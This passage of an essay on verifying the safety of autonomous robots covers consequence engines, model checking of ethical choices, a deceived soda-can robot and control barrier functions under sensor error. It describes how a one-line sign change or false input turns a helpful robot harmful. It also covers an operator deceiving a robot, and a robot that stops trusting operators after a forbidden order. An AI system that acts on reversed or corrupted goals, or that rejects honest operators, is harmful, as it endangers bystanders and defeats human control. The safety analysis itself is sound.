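Here *d* is the distance in metres from the wrong button. Someone standing on the wrong button scores 0.08, and someone a metre away from it scores more than 0.99. The helper then carried out the action with the highest total, provided that the best and worst totals differed by more than 0.2. Changing the one line that calculated the total changed how the robot behaved:

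| Total | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| The person's score | Pointed out the right button if the person was heading for the wrong one |
| The robot's own score | Walked to the right button itself, whatever the person did |
| Minus the person's score | Pointed out the wrong button if the person was heading for the right one |

Vanderelst and Winfield worried that designers would make such a change on purpose. They concluded that engineering can't prevent this and that the problem requires governance backed by legislation. But a minus sign can also appear by accident. Computers usually store the sign of such a number in a single bit, so one corrupted bit could turn the helpful robot into the harmful one.

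The experiment does not show that this is likely. The researchers knew which line to change, and random damage to a program would more often crash it or make its choices erratic. A permanent sign error would also be easy to find in testing, because the robot would give bad advice in every trial.

Wrong input is harder to find because an engineer who inspected the code would find nothing wrong with it. If somebody told the helper that the left button was correct when it was not, the unchanged ethical program would steer the person to the wrong button, just as the harmful version did. If raiders captured the soldiers' radios, the depot robot could make the same mistake and protect the raiders from the soldiers.

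This kind of controller searches for the best action, so if its scores are reversed, it searches just as thoroughly for the worst one. An ethical governor with its output reversed would also be dangerous, since it would permit unlawful attacks and block lawful ones, but it would not look for the most harmful attack.

Vanderelst and Winfield consider making each robot verify its ethical rules with a secure server, which would disable the robot if the check failed. They doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. It should work better against accidental corruption, because corrupted rules are unlikely to pass the check. But a weapon without a link to the server would have to run the check on board, and verifying the rules would not detect false data.

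### Proving that an agent chooses the least bad plan

Testing covers only some of the situations a program may meet. Model checking explores every possible run of a program, or of a simplified model of it, and checks whether a logical statement holds in all of them. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied it to the software of a simulated unmanned civilian aircraft.

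The software includes an *agent*, a program that chooses plans on the basis of stored beliefs and goals. When its normal plans fail, a planner supplies new ones, each with a list of the ethical rules it might break. The agent chooses the plan whose worst violation is the least serious, and compares the remaining violations if there is a tie. In one example, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway:

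| Route | What it might hit or damage, with seriousness |
|---|---|
| Turn left | The aircraft itself (1), runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | The aircraft itself (1), a member of staff (3) |
| Continue straight on | An aircraft with people on board (4) |

In another example, a second aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the rules of the air require, but the other aircraft keeps coming, so the agent turns left. Dennis and colleagues used a model checker to explore every order in which the agent's emergency plans might succeed or fail. It proved that whenever the agent chose a plan that broke a rule, the agent believed that every untried plan broke a rule at least as serious. Each proof took less than half a minute and covered only 54 states of the program, and the researchers left open how well the method would work on larger programs.

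This is much stronger evidence than a series of successful tests, because it covers every case within the model. The method is still in use, and *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends it for robots in dangerous places. The checker examines the same code that the robot will run, but it does so beforehand and therefore does not slow the robot down.

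### Why a false belief lies outside the proof

The model checker's proof is about the agent's beliefs. A later paper, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), makes this explicit in its abstract, which claims only that the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs".

This limit is reasonable, because proving that an aircraft will never hit anybody would require an accurate model of the whole airport. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) instead give the agent every possible combination of perceptions and check its choices. The guarantee is therefore about the system's decisions, "not about its external effects". It holds even when the agent's perceptions are false, because the agent still makes the right choice for what it believes.

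To get from there to a conclusion about the world takes another premise:

1. The agent never chooses an action that it believes will harm a civilian.
2. If an action will harm a civilian, the agent believes that it will.
3. Therefore the agent never chooses an action that will harm a civilian.

Model checking can prove the first statement, but the second depends on the sensors and the recognition software, and a silent fault makes it false. If a scratched lens causes the depot robot to label a road worker as a raider, the robot can shoot him without breaking the rule that engineers proved it follows.

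The brake example has this kind of gap. In its code, the agent believes all is well unless it believes the brakes have failed. If the brakes fail but the sensor does not report it, the agent will follow a normal take-off route. It may ask for other plans once it detects that this one is not working, but by then the aircraft ahead will be closer. A safer rule would require a recent successful brake test before the agent could believe all is well.

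Proofs are more useful for faults that the robot can detect. Engineers could prove, for example, that the depot robot never fires while it believes its camera is damaged. The remaining risk would be that the fault monitor, which supplies that belief, misses a fault, as the gatepost check described earlier can.

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rewrote the consequence engine in a form that they could model-check. They gave it four actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes, for a total of 65,536 cases. They proved that the engine would choose an action that would let a person fall into the hole only if every other action would do so too. This proof about the engine's choices doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because every available action might let the person fall.

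They also put the engine in a simulated world, a five-by-five grid with a robot, two people and a hole. At each step, each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The first person never fell in, but the second did with a probability of about 72%. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, which often left the hole between it and the second person. The engine chose correctly from the moves it considered, but it looked only one move ahead, so it could not avoid positions from which every later move was bad.

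The rules may also be wrong. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a simulated smart home that was supposed to evacuate people from a fire at night. Its programmers gave turning on the lights a value of −1, because it used electricity, and gave people's safety a value of 10. They also gave the home an ethical principle that forbade using a bad consequence to bring about a good one. People needed the lights to find their way out, but the principle ruled out turning them on, so the home did not evacuate anyone.

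A proof that the software followed its principle would have succeeded, so Dennis and Fisher recommend also checking whether the rules give the right answer in particular scenarios, such as whether the home always evacuates people in a fire. For the depot robot, engineers could add scenarios with a cracked lens or a broken siren, but they would have to think of each one.

### A perfect moral reasoner with bad input

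Briggs argues in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* that even perfect moral reasoning would not be enough. He imagines a robot whose only rule forbids it to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The robot correctly refuses an order to knock down a red tower that belongs to somebody else, who is away. But if the operator tells it to drive straight ahead while the tower is in front of it, the robot knocks the tower down, unless a programmer has added the fact that driving into a tower destroys it.

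Suppose a programmer adds that fact. The operator then claims that the robot's sensor is malfunctioning and that the tower is green. A robot that trusts its operator will knock the tower down. An improved version tests its sensors, finds them working and rejects the claim. The operator then says that the owner has given him the tower. The last version stops believing anyone who has given it a forbidden order. This prevents such deception, but it also makes the robot useless to an honest operator who gives a forbidden order because he forgot which tower is which.

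Briggs argues that a moral reasoner never works on the world directly. Other software has to turn sensor readings and conversations into facts such as "this tower belongs to the operator", and an error at that stage leads to a wrong action however good the reasoning is. The argument is sound, and it applies to damage as well as deception. It also limits how much a better governor or a longer proof could help the depot robot, because neither would change the label on the road worker.

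The version that tests its sensors would cope badly with a silent fault. The depot robot's twisted camera passes every routine check, so this version would reject a soldier's correct warning that it was aiming at the wrong person. A safer robot would accept any warning from a soldier that would stop an attack, but look for independent evidence before accepting a claim that would allow one. It would still have to confirm that the warning came from a soldier, or raiders could stop it from firing by claiming to be road workers.

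### Keeping a robot within safe limits

The controllers described so far choose between separate actions. A *control barrier function* limits a robot's movement from moment to moment. According to *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), engineers use such functions for robots, self-driving vehicles and satellites. The function *h*(*x*) turns the robot's state *x*, such as its position and speed, into a number that is zero or more when the robot is safe. A filter then changes the robot's commands as little as possible while making sure that

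rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α* × *h*

where *α* is a positive constant. When *h* is large, the robot may approach the limit quickly. As *h* shrinks, it has to slow down, and when *h* reaches zero it may not go any further. If the robot starts in a safe state and the condition always holds, *h* never becomes negative.

Suppose the depot robot must stay at least 5 metres from people, and its programmers add a margin of 1 metre. If *d* is the distance to a person standing still, then *h* = *d* − 6. Driving towards the person at speed *v* reduces *h* at the same rate, so with *α* = 0.5 per second the condition becomes

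*v* ≤ 0.5 × (*d* − 6)

If the planner orders a speed of 4 metres per second, the filter does nothing until the robot is 14 metres away. It then slows the robot gradually, to 2 metres per second at 10 metres and to a stop at 6.

The filter can only use the measured distance. If the rangefinder reads too high, the robot will stop too close:

| Error in rangefinder | Where the robot stops | Does it keep 5 metres away? |
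|---|---|---|
| None | 6 metres away | Yes |
| 0.8 metres too far | 5.2 metres away | Yes |
| 3 metres too far | 3 metres away | No |
| 8 metres too far | It can hit the person at 1 metre per second | No |

The guarantee holds while the error is smaller than the margin and fails when it is larger. The filter works correctly in every row, and the value of *h* it calculates never becomes negative.

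The direction of the error matters too. The jammed zoom lens described earlier made a lorry appear half as far away as it was, which led the planner to choose the machine gun. In this filter, the same fault would make the robot stop 12 metres from the person instead of 6. The same fault can therefore make a robot drive more cautiously but shoot less cautiously.

### Allowing for wrong measurements

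If engineers know that the error is never more than *ε* metres, they can build it into the condition by subtracting it from the measured distance:

*v* ≤ 0.5 × (measured distance − *ε* − 5)

The true distance is at least the measured distance minus *ε*, so the robot always stays 5 metres away. Measurement-robust control barrier functions extend this idea to more complicated systems. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* notes that their guarantee requires a known limit on the error. The paper proposes another version and describes its guarantees as stronger than those of earlier methods for this kind of error.

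Engineers usually have to set the limit on sensor error by testing a healthy sensor. If the error never exceeded 0.8 metres in tests, a limit of 1 metre is reasonable, but a blow that shifts the rangefinder's readings by 3 metres exceeds it. A limit of 20 metres would cover far more kinds of damage. However, the robot would then stop at a measured distance of 25 metres, so it could never drive past anybody on a road.

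*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) finds a similar trade-off among existing filters. Filters that use a single estimate of the robot's position tend to allow collisions as the error in that estimate grows. Filters that account for a set of possible positions become too cautious when it is unclear which way to steer around an obstacle. If the robot might be slightly to the left or right of a post, for instance, no single turn suits both positions, and the filter may make it stop. The paper presents a learned filter intended to avoid both problems and reports tests on a physical robot. A learned filter may well handle larger errors, but training it on one range of errors does not show how it will behave when damage causes an error outside that range.

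Another approach assumes a limit on how many sensors are wrong instead of how wrong they are. Suppose the depot robot has three rangefinders and uses the middle reading. If two working ones read 9.0 and 9.1 metres and a broken one reads 30, the robot uses 9.1. One sensor can fail by any amount without much effect, but if two fail and read 30 and 31 metres, the robot will use 30 and drive on. Using the smallest reading would be safe as long as at least one rangefinder worked, but a single one stuck at zero would stop the robot.

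*Secure Safety Filter* (2025) applies a safety filter to flight control when an attacker sends false signals to the sensors. A filter that is safe against deliberately false readings should also cope with accidental ones, as long as they meet the same assumptions. The calculation can be slow because the software may have to consider every combination of sensors that could be wrong. With 20 sensors, of which any 5 may be wrong, there are 15,504 combinations. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) aims to make this kind of protection fast enough to use for linear systems, whose mathematics is relatively simple. It is also hard to justify assuming a limit on the number of faulty sensors if one knock to a shared mast can shift them all.

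### Switching to a simple backup

A robot can't always stop as soon as the filter requires, because its brakes have limited force. One solution is a backup controller, a simple program such as "brake as hard as possible". The filter simulates what the backup would do over the next few seconds, and lets the main controller drive only while the backup could still bring the robot to safety.

If the depot robot is moving at 4 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 4 metres per second every second, its stopping distance is

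4² / (2 × 4) = 2 metres

To stay 5 metres from a person, the robot must start braking when it is 7 metres away. If its position estimate may be off by a metre, it should start braking when it measures the distance as 8 metres. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves a similar result for more general systems. Under its assumptions, a filter that has only an estimate of the system's state can keep the actual system safe, even when the available control force is limited.

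The backup also depends on the robot's self-model. If oil on the brake pads cuts the braking force to a quarter, the stopping distance is 8 metres instead of 2. A robot that starts braking 7 metres from a person will then hit them at about 1.4 metres per second, even if its position estimate is perfect. A brake test at the start of each patrol would catch many such faults, but not those that develop during the patrol.

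A backup is most useful when it needs fewer working parts than the controller it replaces. A spring-loaded brake that comes on when the power fails needs neither a camera nor a computer. A backup that steers the robot around people needs at least some of the same sensors as the main controller, so it may fail for the same reason. A backup also depends on whatever triggers the switch to it. If a safety filter has the wrong distance to a person, it may leave the main controller in control until after the collision.

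### Why a wrong label breaks the method

These filters could also limit where a gun points. Suppose the depot robot's filter keeps the gun at least 5° away from anyone labelled as a civilian. If a stone twists the camera by 2°, the gun still stays at least 3° away, which is about 5 metres at a range of 100 metres. Unlike the ethical governor, the filter would protect against some errors in aim caused by silent faults.

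The filter protects only people whom the recognition software has labelled as civilians. If a scratched lens makes the software label a road worker as a raider, the filter lets the gun turn towards him. A larger margin would not help, because the wrong label removes the whole 5° margin. Engineers can set a limit on the error in a distance and allow for it, but they can't do the same for a label, which is either right or wrong. The filter could instead keep the gun away from everyone, whatever their label, but then the robot could never aim at a raider.
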